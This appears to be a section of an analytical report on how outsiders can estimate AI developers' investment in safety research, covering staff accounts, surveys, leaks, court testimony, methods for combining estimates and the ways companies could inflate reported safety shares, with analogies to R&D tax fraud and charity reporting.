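Calvin French-Owen published a more favourable account of OpenAI in July 2025. Willison (2025) notes in *Reflections on OpenAI* that French-Owen had spent just over a year there, while the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people. French-Owen wrote that safety was a bigger part of the company than readers of its online critics might guess, and that many people were developing safety systems. Most of the work he saw dealt with practical risks, such as abuse and self-harm, rather than with AI seeking power.

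French-Owen's account is compatible with Leike's, because OpenAI could have expanded its work on the safety of current products while giving superintelligence research less than it had promised. French-Owen had a view of the wider company but did not run a safety team, while Leike knew his own team's difficulties in detail.

Sutskever's farewell also sounded very different from his co-leader Leike's. He said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). But Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had not helped direct the team since November 2023, and he left while OpenAI still had its restrictive exit terms. Neither he nor French-Owen said that safety researchers had enough compute.

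### Legal protection

Whistleblower laws protect some of these disclosures. The SEC bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it, and in July 2024 whistleblowers asked it to investigate OpenAI's agreements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans the largest AI developers from punishing employees responsible for managing critical risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A US bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would add federal protection for reports about AI security flaws and violations.

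These protections fit reports of danger or lawbreaking better than complaints about a budget. An employee who tells a journalist that a safety team received 2% of compute instead of 20% may have revealed confidential information without reporting anything illegal. If the company had given investors a false figure, for instance in an S-1 filing, the employee could report a possible securities violation to the SEC, and the protections might then apply.

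## Staff surveys, leaked documents and court records

An anonymous survey could reach employees who think safety work has enough resources, as well as critics who are afraid to speak publicly. But few if any known surveys of staff at AI developers ask whether safety teams have enough people or computing power.

### Who has asked the staff

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees. It worked with Coventry University to develop an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The listed topics are awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and where staff can take them. They do not include resources for safety work. AIWI also says it does not compare or rank companies, so its results may reveal little about any one developer.

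To check that anonymous respondents work at these companies, AIWI relies first on its recruitment methods, then looks for conflicting answers and asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer. A former employee with a grudge might still pass. AIWI also promises to collect no metadata, yet says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. An employee who fears exposure might notice this and abandon the survey.

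Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about AI's effect on their work. In August 2025, when it had about 3,000 employees, it surveyed 132 engineers and held 53 interviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. It later relied mainly on a survey of only 16 people to conclude that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily replace entry-level researchers, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May 2026, METR criticised that survey's sample size, framing and questions, and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a third party should ideally survey the company's staff instead.

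METR came closer to measuring safety investment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. They also reviewed staffing data and employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They mainly studied how much AI was accelerating research, but had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

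The check could have tested Anthropic's estimate that safety research used 6% of its R&D compute. Dropping it leaves outsiders with only the company's word for the figure, which may still be correct. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic called compute information commercially sensitive and said it would give evaluators deep access instead of publishing such details. It had just started giving a METR team "employee-like access", so a later assessment could still cover how much compute goes to safety research.

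Fifteen people are too few to show what a whole company thinks, but they may be enough to establish a fact. One manager who assigns chips can say how many the safety teams get, and an evaluator with access to usage records can check the answer.

The terms of access affect how much of this the public learns. Anthropic could redact the report, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. If a report on safety compute were published under the same terms, readers might learn that a figure existed without seeing it. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It took no payment from Anthropic, but one member of its team received and declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

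### What non-response does to a survey

Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 staff at one developer, 100 answer, and 60 of them say safety is under-resourced. The true share of the 1,000 who hold this view could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 900 who didn't answer agrees, to 96%, if all of them do. A news report might still say that 60% of staff hold it.

The economist Charles Manski set out this kind of worst-case calculation in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989). In general:

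Lowest possible share = response rate × share of respondents who agree

Highest possible share = lowest possible share + (1 − response rate)

The gap between the two is the share of people who did not answer, so even a 70% response rate would leave a gap of 30 percentage points. The usual margin of error, about 9 points in this example, does not include that gap because it is calculated as if chance alone decided who answered.

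Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the 900:

| Assumption | True share | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% to 96% | It can't, if the answers are honest |
| The 900 hold the same views as the 100 | About 60% | Staff with complaints may be keener to answer |
| Critics were at least as likely to answer as everyone else | 6% to 60% | Critics may be more afraid of retaliation |
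| The share of critics among the 900 is within 20 points of 60% | 42% to 78% | The survey contains no evidence for the 20 points |

Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* cites anonymous surveys in which AI employees said they feared retaliation. The surveys could understate that fear, because the most frightened employees may not have answered.

Weighting the answers by team can correct some of the error. Suppose the developer has 100 safety staff and 900 others, and 50 people from each group answer. If 45 of the safety staff and 15 of the others call safety under-resourced, the raw result is again 60%. But safety staff are only a tenth of the company, so the weighted result is 10% × 90% + 90% × 30%, or 36%. Weighting assumes the people who answered are typical of their group. It also requires respondents to name their team, which can identify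 someone on a small team. AIWI does not even require people to name their employer.

A better method is to choose some of the non-respondents at random and try hard to get their answers. Suppose the surveyor picks 50 of the 900, and 40 of them reply, of whom 10 call safety under-resourced. Depending on the views of the 10 who didn't reply, between 20% and 40% of the 50 agree. If the same range holds for all 900, the company-wide share is between 24% and 42%, before allowing for the small size of the follow-up sample. The company could do this easily because it has a list of its staff. An outside group usually has no such list, and it would also need to know who had already answered, which makes it hard to keep the survey anonymous.

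Surveys open to anyone at several companies may not have a known response rate. If 20,000 people were eligible, 100 answered and 60 of those agreed with a statement, the share of all eligible people who agree could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.8%.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, which Fortune (2026) reported as a sign of growing concern about AI's dangers. The number of signatures is also a limited measure of staff opinion, because employees who did not sign may have disagreed, felt afraid or never seen the letter.

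People who take part in a study can also withhold the information that matters most. When METR (2026) studied how AI affects software developers' speed, 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This probably made the estimated benefit of AI too low. Similarly, safety staff could answer every question in a survey on resources except the one about their budget.

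### Asking for facts instead of impressions

Even a complete set of answers may be inaccurate if the question asks people to estimate something they have never measured. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by an average of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated the benefit. METR removed anomalous answers from only 3% of respondents, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

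Answers to "Is safety under-resourced?" also depend on how dangerous the respondent thinks AI is. Safety staff could more reliably say how many chips their team used last month, or how many of its last ten requests for compute were granted. Asking capabilities teams the same questions would allow a comparison, which the accounts of OpenAI's Superalignment team lack, though the surveyor would also need to know how much compute each request was for.

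### Leaked documents and compilations

Researchers can use an internal budget to answer such questions without relying on anyone's memory. It usually has a date and an author, and it was written for colleagues who were likely to notice a wrong number. But the person who leaks it chooses which pages to pass on, and even a genuine page can mislead readers who don't know what its figures cover.

Facebook provides an example from outside AI development. In October 2021, Sheera Frenkel and Davey Alba of The New York Times reported on internal documents, one of which showed that 87% of the company's budget for time spent classifying misinformation went to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world. Facebook replied that the figures were incomplete because they left out its outside fact-checking partners, most of whom were in other countries. The document and the reply could both be accurate,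 since they covered different things.

Teams may not receive everything a budget allocates to them, and only usage records would show the shortfall. Suppose a leaked document allocates 2,000 of a lab's 40,000 chips to safety researchers for three months, or 5%. If the lab then diverts 1,200 of those chips to a large training run for two months, the researchers get 3,600 chip-months out of 120,000, or 3%.

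The OpenAI Files, published in June 2025, is mostly a compilation of public material, despite a name that suggests a leak. Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, reports that two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, drew on legal complaints, social media posts, media reports and open letters. Much of the report is about OpenAI's leaders and how they run the company. Nolan cites no figures from it for safety staff, budgets or compute.

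Compiling scattered statements about OpenAI makes it easier to compare them and notice contradictions, but it does not create new evidence. The compilers also wanted the company to reform, so they had little reason to look for evidence that its safety teams were well funded. AIWI has published a collection of 6 named whistleblowers' cases and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other technology companies. The collection can't show how common these concerns are, because it includes only people who had a concern to report.

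### Testimony and exhibits

Under US federal law, court witnesses who lie under oath about something that matters to the case can get up to five years in prison, a penalty that leakers and survey respondents don't face. The penalty is most useful for making specific claims reliable, since prosecutors have to prove that the witness knew a statement was false. The other side's lawyers can also question the witness.

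At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former employee Rosie Campbell said the company had been very focused on research when she joined in 2021. "Over time it became more like a product-focused organization," she testified, according to NeuronFeed. That statement would be almost impossible to disprove, but other parts of her evidence were easier to check. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she left in 2024 after OpenAI disbanded her AGI readiness team. She also said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. The incident is evidence of how the companies followed safety procedures, but it does not show how much OpenAI spent on them.

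Testimony from Zico Kolter and Greg Brockman gives more direct evidence about resources. Kolter put the number of OpenAI's safety staff at about 200, and Brockman forecast $50bn of spending on compute in 2026. If each of the 200 costs $1m to $2m a year, the total is at most $0.4bn, or less than 1% of the compute bill. The size of OpenAI's safety investment therefore depends mainly on how much of that compute goes to safety, which neither figure shows. The $50bn is also only a forecast, and a witness who sincerely believes a forecast does not commit perjury if it turns out to be wrong.

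The side that introduces a court exhibit must offer evidence that it is genuine, and the opposing side can often insist that the court also see the parts left out. Readers still need to distinguish what a document proposes from what was done. *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* describes an early email to Musk proposing a Safety Board, whose approval would be a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. The sender suggested that he and Musk be its first two members, with perhaps three more joining over the following year. The email is good evidence of the proposal, but it doesn't show that the board ever met or had any staff.

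The legal question also limits what a trial reveals. Musk claimed that OpenAI had violated its charitable mission, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Neither side had to establish how much compute the safety teams received. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that when Musk said running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk", OpenAI's lawyer got him to agree that this applied to his own company, xAI. The admission is credible because it hurt Musk's own side, but it gives no information about xAI's safety budget. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he planned to appeal (KTVU's *Live updates*, 2026), but the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI's safety teams had enough resources.

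The lawsuits that US states brought against OpenAI in 2026 may be more useful if they depend on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The complaints contain allegations that the states have yet to prove, and the states' lawyers choose the most damaging facts. But before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, which could include staffing plans and compute records. Companies often ask judges to keep such records secret, and many cases settle before the public sees them.

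Congress can demand records without suing anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants lawmakers to see METR's full report. That report would not contain a conclusion about Anthropic's safety compute, because METR never finished the check, so lawmakers would also have to ask for the underlying compute records.

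## Combining estimates that disagree

A company's own figure, a headcount and a leaked share usually don't match. Triangulation means using several methods with different weaknesses to narrow down an answer. Debbie Lawlor, Kate Tilling and George Davey Smith (2016) set out rules for it in *Triangulation in Aetiological Epidemiology*, a paper about finding the causes of disease. They recommend methods whose main biases are unrelated, and ideally some that err in opposite directions.

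For safety investment, the procedure has five steps:

1. Restate each estimate with its numerator, denominator and period.
2. Convert the estimates to a common measure where the data allow it, and set aside any that can't be converted.
3. Write down which way each estimate probably errs, before comparing them.
4. Trace each estimate to its original source, and count those with the same source once.
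5. Combine what is left into a range.

Stating exactly what each estimate measures can be enough to explain a disagreement. Epoch AI cites two comparisons between Anthropic and OpenAI for 2025. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 GW, over 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. The capacity figure is for the end of the year, while the bill covers the whole year. Both could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year.

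Converting a share of R&D compute into a share of all compute is harder when R&D's share of the total changes quickly. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute budget on R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025. If a safety team received 6% of R&D compute in both years, its share of all compute would have fallen from about 4.5% to 3%.

The choice of denominator also affects how large a change looks. Dean and Larsen illustrate their plan for slowing AI development with hypothetical splits of compute before and after it. Non-capabilities R&D nearly triples as a share of all compute, from 4% to 11%. As a share of R&D compute, it rises more than sixfold, from 6% to 37%, because capabilities R&D also falls from 64% to 19% of all compute.

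If one method can only miss safety work and another can only overcount it, the true amount lies between their results. When two methods err in the same direction, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are accurate. For example, a search of job titles and a list of paper authors both miss an engineer with a vague title who builds safeguards and never publishes.

Several articles may also contain only one or two pieces of original reporting. On OpenAI's Superalignment team, Quartz relied on Fortune (2024), and Tech Brew took its figure of 1% to 2% from The New Yorker. Even separate sources can share errors. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how many independent sources a group of equally accurate but correlated ones is worth:

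Equivalent independent sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between their errors. If Fortune's half a dozen sources had errors with a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 1.7 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more sources could never make the total worth more than two independent ones.

### Hard bounds

A hard bound is a limit that follows from arithmetic or a reliable record. Safety research is part of R&D, so if it takes 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute, it can't take more than 6% of all the company's compute. When several bounds apply to the same quantity, the combined range runs from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound. If the lower end is above the upper end, at least one bound is wrong or the bounds describe different quantities.

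Gan calculated from Anthropic's S-1 that compute for paying customers was at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's earlier budget for 2025 implies 40%, slightly over the limit. The two sources may count different things as compute, but an estimate that exceeds a firm upper limit on the same quantity has to be revised.

The 2026 bound makes a bigger difference. Assumed gross margins of 60% to 75% imply that $3.1bn to $5.6bn of the third quarter's $9.9bn compute bill went to uses other than serving customers. If the bound for the first half still held in the third quarter, at least $7.2bn went to uses other than serving paying customers, and that whole range is too low.

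The $7.2bn includes compute for free users and for Anthropic's internal use, which the S-1 doesn't separate from research, so it is not a lower bound on R&D.

### Averaging on a logarithmic scale

Independent estimates of the same quantity can be averaged. Estimates of safety investment usually come from multiplying uncertain numbers, such as chips, prices and shares, so they tend to be wrong by a factor. An ordinary average gives too much weight to the high ones. Averaging the logarithms treats an estimate that is twice the true value and one that is half of it as equally wrong:

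log(combined estimate) = w₁ × log(x₁) + w₂ × log(x₂) + … + wₙ × log(xₙ)

The x's are the estimates and the w's are weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, the result is the geometric mean. Two estimates of 2% and 8% have an ordinary average of 5% and a geometric mean of 4%, which is twice the lower estimate and half the higher one.

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, including Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre. The average guess was 2,644 because a few guesses were enormous, but the geometric mean was 132. When students saw one another's guesses, their answers moved closer together without becoming more accurate. The same may happen when analysts read each other's estimates before making their own.

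More reliable estimates should get more weight. A common rule makes each weight proportional to 1 ÷ (log of the error factor)². Suppose the 2% is probably right to within a factor of 1.5 and the 8% to within a factor of 3. Their weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the combined estimate is about 2.4%. These error factors are guesses, so the report should still show the original 2% and 8%. The method also can't handle an estimate of zero, such as one from a search that finds no safety staff, because zero has no logarithm.

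Averaging is wrong when estimates measure different things. The geometric mean of OpenAI's promised 20% and the middle of the reported 1% to 2% is about 5%, but that doesn't estimate either what the company promised or what the team received. Averaging also fails when only one of two accounts can be right. EconoTimes and IT之家 disagree about whether Anthropic's 12% figure measures AI-driven research or safety research, and no weighted average would resolve that.

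### OpenAI's 20% and the reported 1% to 2%

OpenAI's promised 20% was a share of a fixed total, the compute it had secured by July 2023, whereas the 1% to 2% that the Superalignment team reportedly received is probably a share of a growing one. Suppose the promise meant a fifth of the 2023 stock for one year, spread evenly over the promised four years. The team would then have 5% of the 2023 stock at any time. If OpenAI's total compute had meanwhile grown fourfold, its share of the new total would be:

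20% ÷ 4 ÷ 4 = 1.25%

This falls within the reported range, but the fourfold growth is an assumption. Epoch AI's tentative estimates of OpenAI's chips support fourfold growth per year, but they start at the end of 2023, almost six months after the promise, with the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. Extending that rate backwards gives about 50,000 for July 2023.

The team lasted only ten months. At that growth rate, OpenAI's compute would have grown 3.2-fold over those months and averaged 1.9 times its starting level. The table shows the team's share for different growth factors. The last column uses a more generous reading of the promise, in which the team has 20% of the 2023 compute stock for all ten months.

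| Total compute, relative to July 2023 | When this applies, at fourfold growth a year | Share if the team has 5% of the 2023 stock | Share if it has 20% of the 2023 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2023 | 5% | 20% |
| 1.9 | Average over the team's ten months | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| 3.2 | When OpenAI dissolved the team | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| 4 | July 2024 | 1.25% | 5% |
| 16 | July 2025 | 0.3% | 1.25% |

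A team with 5% of the 2023 stock would have had between 1% and 2% of the total only from about March to September 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team in May, so this share would match the reported 1% to 2% for little more than the team's last two months. If the reported figure is an average over the team's whole existence, the team received about 940 to 1,880 H100 equivalents. That is roughly 40% to 75% of the 2,500 that the even schedule required, and less than a fifth of the 10,000 due on the more generous reading.

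Other assumptions move the result in both directions:

- OpenAI's data-centre power grew about threefold a year, more slowly than its computing power, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. With threefold growth, the even schedule gives 2% when OpenAI dissolved the team, instead of 1.6%.
- "Secured" may include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If it had secured the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by July 2023 while running 50,000, the promised amount doubles. The even schedule then gives 5.3% over the team's life, well above the reported share.
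- According to Tech Brew, the team's 1% to 2% was on the oldest hardware. If the figure is a share of chips, and each of the team's chips had a third of the average chip's power, the team had only 0.3% to 0.7% of OpenAI's computing power.

This arithmetic doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promise. The 1.25% comes from assuming that OpenAI supplied a quarter of the promised compute each year, so it can't be evidence that OpenAI did. A company that had forgotten its promise and given the team whatever chips were spare could have reached the same percentage. Even if OpenAI had followed that schedule, it would have supplied only about a fifth of the promised compute by the time it dissolved the team. Whether it supplied the rest depends on what other teams received afterwards.

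The calculation shows that a more than tenfold gap between the two percentages doesn't by itself mean they contradict each other. Critics who compare 20% with 1% to 2% without allowing for growth overstate the shortfall.

### Four kinds of evidence about Anthropic

The evidence about Anthropic looks contradictory. The company estimates that safety research takes about 6% of its R&D compute. Parmy Olson's staffing estimate for four developers suggests that few of their employees work on safety, and according to an analysis of Anthropic's publications, the share about safety was falling. Yet in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in its AI Safety Index, a scorecard that rates developers' safety policies and practices, mostly from material the companies supply.

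| Evidence | What it measures | Period | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute share | Safety research as a share of R&D compute | One week in July 2026 | Too low for a broad definition of safety |
| Staffing estimate | Full-time safety staff as a share of all staff | March 2026 | Probably too low if it relies on job titles |
| Safety posts | Safety posts as a share of posts on Anthropic's main site | 2021 to 2025 | Too low in later years if safety posts moved to another site |
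| Scorecard grade | Policies and practices, against the scorer's criteria | 2025 | Probably favours companies that publish more |

If the separate figures for OpenAI and xAI belong to Olson's count, about 170 safety staff remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in August 2025. If it had not shrunk by March, those 170 would be at most 5.7% of its staff, even if they all worked there. This is close to the 6% for compute, but the two figures don't confirm each other, because a company could give its safety staff a tenth or ten times as much compute per person without changing the headcount.

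Salaries and compute are separate parts of safety investment, so the right way to combine them is to add them up in dollars. For the third quarter of 2026:

- At least $7.2bn of compute spending went to uses other than paying customers, if the earlier bound still held. Suppose between half and all of this $7.2bn was for R&D. At 6%, safety research used $0.22bn to $0.43bn of compute.
- Suppose Anthropic had between half and all of the 170 safety staff, at a loaded cost of $1m to $2m a year each. They cost $0.02bn to $0.09bn for the quarter.
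- The total is about $0.24bn to $0.52bn, or 1.4% to 3% of the $17.5bn in operating expenses.

The evidence therefore supports a rough range for Anthropic's spending on safety research, under a narrow definition that excludes safeguard classifiers, misuse teams and dual-purpose work. The calculation depends on whether a single July week was typical of the quarter. Gan notes that the 6% figure also relies on best-effort labels of what the compute was for.

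These estimates do not establish a trend in safety investment. The compute share and the staffing estimate each cover one date. The count of posts is the only series, and it may be falling because Anthropic publishes safety work elsewhere. Safety investment could also rise even if its share really fell. If a company's R&D compute quadruples while safety's share of it halves, safety research gets twice as much compute as before.

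The falling share of posts and the top grade are also compatible, because the post count compares Anthropic with its own past and the grade compares it with other developers. Anthropic could be doing proportionally less than before and still more than its competitors. A top grade is compatible with a 6% share because the best company in a group may still spend little.

The grade supports a ranking of policies and practices, but not of money, people or compute. The staffing figures can't rank developers on those either. OpenAI had about 200 safety staff and, like Anthropic, around 3,000 employees in mid-2025. That would put OpenAI slightly ahead on safety staff, but the figures are too rough and too far apart in time to establish this. No other developer's published figure is comparable with the 6%.

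### Reporting the result

A combined estimate should give a range, the assumption that affects it most, and an observation that would change it. A single midpoint doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is, though it is easier to quote. Readers also need to know whether each end of the range is a hard bound or somebody's judgement.

For OpenAI, a suitable statement would be "The Superalignment team reportedly received 1% to 2% of the company's compute, or roughly 40% to 75% of what an even four-year schedule required." The second range depends most on the assumption that OpenAI had secured the equivalent of 50,000 H100s by July 2023. If it had secured 100,000, the team received about 20% to 40% of the required amount. OpenAI's chip contracts from that date and the team's quarterly budgets would replace most of the guesswork.

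For Anthropic, the statement would be that safety research, narrowly defined, cost about 1.4% to 3% of operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026. Within that range, the largest uncertainty is how much of the compute not used for paying customers went to R&D. The definition of safety could matter even more. If counting some dual-purpose work raised safety's share of R&D compute from 6% to 12%, the range would become 2.6% to 5.4%.

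An externally checked breakdown of a full quarter's compute by use would address both problems. The audited reports that Lifland proposes would provide this breakdown, separating AI R&D, safety R&D and customer inference. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators, but they may first have to create the records they need. This is because, according to Gan, the company's S-1 describes its compute as one pool that it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

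## How a published safety figure can be made to look better

Even a careful combination of estimates will be wrong if companies have adjusted the figures that go into it. Companies had little reason to do this while few people asked what share of their resources went to safety. They will have more reason if regulators, investors or job-seekers start to favour companies that report a high share.

### Goodhart's law

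In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it to control something. He was writing about attempts to steer the economy by controlling the money supply. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A safety share is useful only if companies that do more safety work tend to report higher shares. A company can raise its share by doing more of the work, which takes chips and researchers, or by changing what it counts, which takes almost no resources. Each company that changes what it counts weakens the link between the share and the work. It also makes companies that haven't changed their counting look worse by comparison, which gives them a reason to follow.

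Dean and Larsen propose compute disclosures but warn that companies could game them without explicit deception, particularly by using outside compute or by misclassifying capabilities work as safety work. If hundreds of projects are hard to classify and staff give the company the benefit of the doubt each time, the safety total will be too high even though each decision was defensible.

### Six accounting routes

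Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for R&D: 5 for safety research, 20 for dual-purpose work and 75 for other capabilities work. In every row of the table, it uses the same 5 units for safety research.

| What the lab changes | Calculation | Reported safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 of 100 | 5% |
| Relabels all dual-purpose work as safety | 25 of 100 | 25% |
| Leaves a 40-unit training run out of the total | 5 of 60 | 8.3% |
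| Counts 5 units of compliance and product-quality work as safety | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Moves 50 units of capabilities work to a partner | 5 of 50 | 10% |

Relabelling has the largest effect here because the lab does four times as much dual-purpose work as safety research. It is also hard to challenge, since the dual-purpose work does make models somewhat safer. When safety is a small category, relabelling even a modest share of other work can raise the figure substantially. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, reclassifying one-sixteenth of the capabilities R&D would double the non-capabilities figure.

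A company can also change its denominator from one report to the next. Suppose its safety research compute grows from 5 units to 8, while its R&D compute grows from 100 to 200 and its total compute from 200 to 400. Safety's share falls from 5% to 4% of R&D compute and from 2.5% to 2% of total compute. But if the company reports 2.5% of total compute in the first year and 4% of R&D compute in the second, it will appear to have raised its share.

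Choosing which week to report has a smaller effect. If the weekly share is normally distributed with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about one percentage point, a company that publishes only its best week of the year can expect to report about 7.3%. It could raise the figure further by scheduling its largest safety experiments for the week it plans to report.

Compliance and product quality work is harder to classify. A test for dangerous abilities is safety work even if the law requires it. Privacy lawyers prevent some harm, as do engineers who reduce factual errors, but a company would employ most of them even if it had no interest in AI safety. Lawyers use few chips, so counting them as safety staff raises safety's share of spending or staff much more than its share of compute.

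A lab can make existing spending look new by announcing a total instead of an increase. If a lab that already spends $150m a year on safety promises $1bn over five years, it would have spent $750m of that anyway, and the promise adds only $50m a year. The announcement overstates the lab's spending further if part of the $1bn is free computing time for outside researchers, valued at the price customers pay instead of the lab's cost.

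A lab can raise its reported safety share by moving capabilities work to a partner, which shrinks the denominator. It might pay another company to generate training data, or train a model jointly on the partner's chips. A share based on headcount rises in the same way when contractors replace employees who don't work on safety.

A lab can combine these routes. If it relabelled its dual-purpose work as safety, also counted the 5 units of compliance and quality work, and moved 50 units of other work to a partner, it would report 30 units of safety work out of 50, or 60%.

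### R&D tax breaks in China and the UK

For decades, governments have rewarded companies for reporting R&D spending, and researchers have measured how companies respond. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a programme that cut the tax rate on profits to 15%, well below the standard rate. To qualify, a firm had to spend more than a set share of its sales on R&D. From 2008 the threshold was 6% for small firms, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones.

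Tax records showed unusually many firms just above the threshold for their size, but no clusters at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms already paid low taxes before 2008, and they began to cluster at 3% only after a reform ended that advantage. The tax break had clearly changed what firms reported, but the clusters alone could not show whether firms were doing more R&D.

Chinese accounting rules place R&D within administrative expenses, alongside items such as office equipment and business travel. Chen and colleagues found that other administrative expenses dropped suddenly at each R&D threshold. For large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. This suggests that some firms had relabelled ordinary office costs as R&D.

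Chen and colleagues then built a model of firms' choices and estimated that relabelling accounted for an average of 24.2% of all reported R&D. Their earlier draft, revised in 2019, attributed 30% of the increase in reported R&D to relabelling, which is a different measure.

The tax break also increased actual R&D, by 16.4% at the median participating firm according to the model. Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms had understated sales, the denominator, perhaps because the tax authority had invoices from their customers and managers wanted to report high sales. AI developers' total compute may be similarly hard to understate if cloud providers keep records of it, in which case it would be easier for developers to change how they classify projects.

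Some of the drop in other expenses may have occurred because firms started to record R&D they had previously overlooked, or shifted money from administration to research. When Chen and colleagues assumed that such legitimate changes explained a quarter of the drop, most of their estimates barely changed.

The UK tax authority checks a random sample of claims for R&D tax relief. It estimated that error and fraud made up 16.7% of relief in 2020–21 and found that about half of all claims broke the rules in some way, according to the blog post *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026), which also mentions claims for footballers' wages. *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) gives the rate of error and fraud as 17.6% in 2021–22 and 9.9% in 2022–23.

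HMRC, the tax authority, put the rate for 2023–24 at 6.4%, or £493m, in its 2025–26 annual report. The rate was 11.1% in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies and 3.2% in the other main scheme. HMRC attributes the improvement partly to requiring more information with each claim from 2023, though it also changed how it estimates errors in large businesses' claims. The rate was still high enough for the government's auditor to qualify its opinion on HMRC's accounts, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts*.

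These rates combine fraud with honest mistakes. HMRC can calculate them only because the legal definition of R&D lets inspectors identify incorrect claims. Nobody can calculate an error rate for safety shares while each developer writes its own definition.

### Charities and the programme ratio

Many donors judge a charity by its programme ratio, the share of its spending that goes directly to its mission. As with a safety share, an organisation can improve this ratio by putting costs into one category instead of another.

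*Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) compared US charities' tax returns with reports on telemarketing campaigns that the charities had paid for. Every charity in the sample therefore had fundraising costs, but 16% of the annual returns listed none, and another 20% appeared to understate them.

In one worked example, a charity spends $60,000 on programmes, $10,000 on administration and $20,000 on fundraising. A telemarketing firm then raises $25,000 for it, keeps $18,750 as a fee and hands over $6,250, which the charity spends on programmes. Reported correctly, programmes make up 58% of the charity's total spending. If the charity records only the $6,250 it received, the fee disappears from its total spending and the programme share rises to 69%. If it records the fee but calls half of it a programme cost, the share is 66%. The first method corresponds to moving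 work to a partner, and the second to relabelling.

A published figure can also omit costs that a related organisation pays. *Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting* (Allen, Corradino and McAllister, 2024) examines charities whose fundraising and administration costs are paid by legally separate organisations. The US tax form does not combine the two sets of accounts, so a charity can report low overheads without breaking the rules. An AI developer with a research joint venture could similarly leave out the venture's costs by calculating its safety share from the parent company's accounts alone.

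Nonprofit Quarterly reported an analysis by Scripps Howard News Service in which 41% of US nonprofits with budgets of at least $1m said they spent nothing on fundraising. That may have been true of a few of them, but probably not of most.

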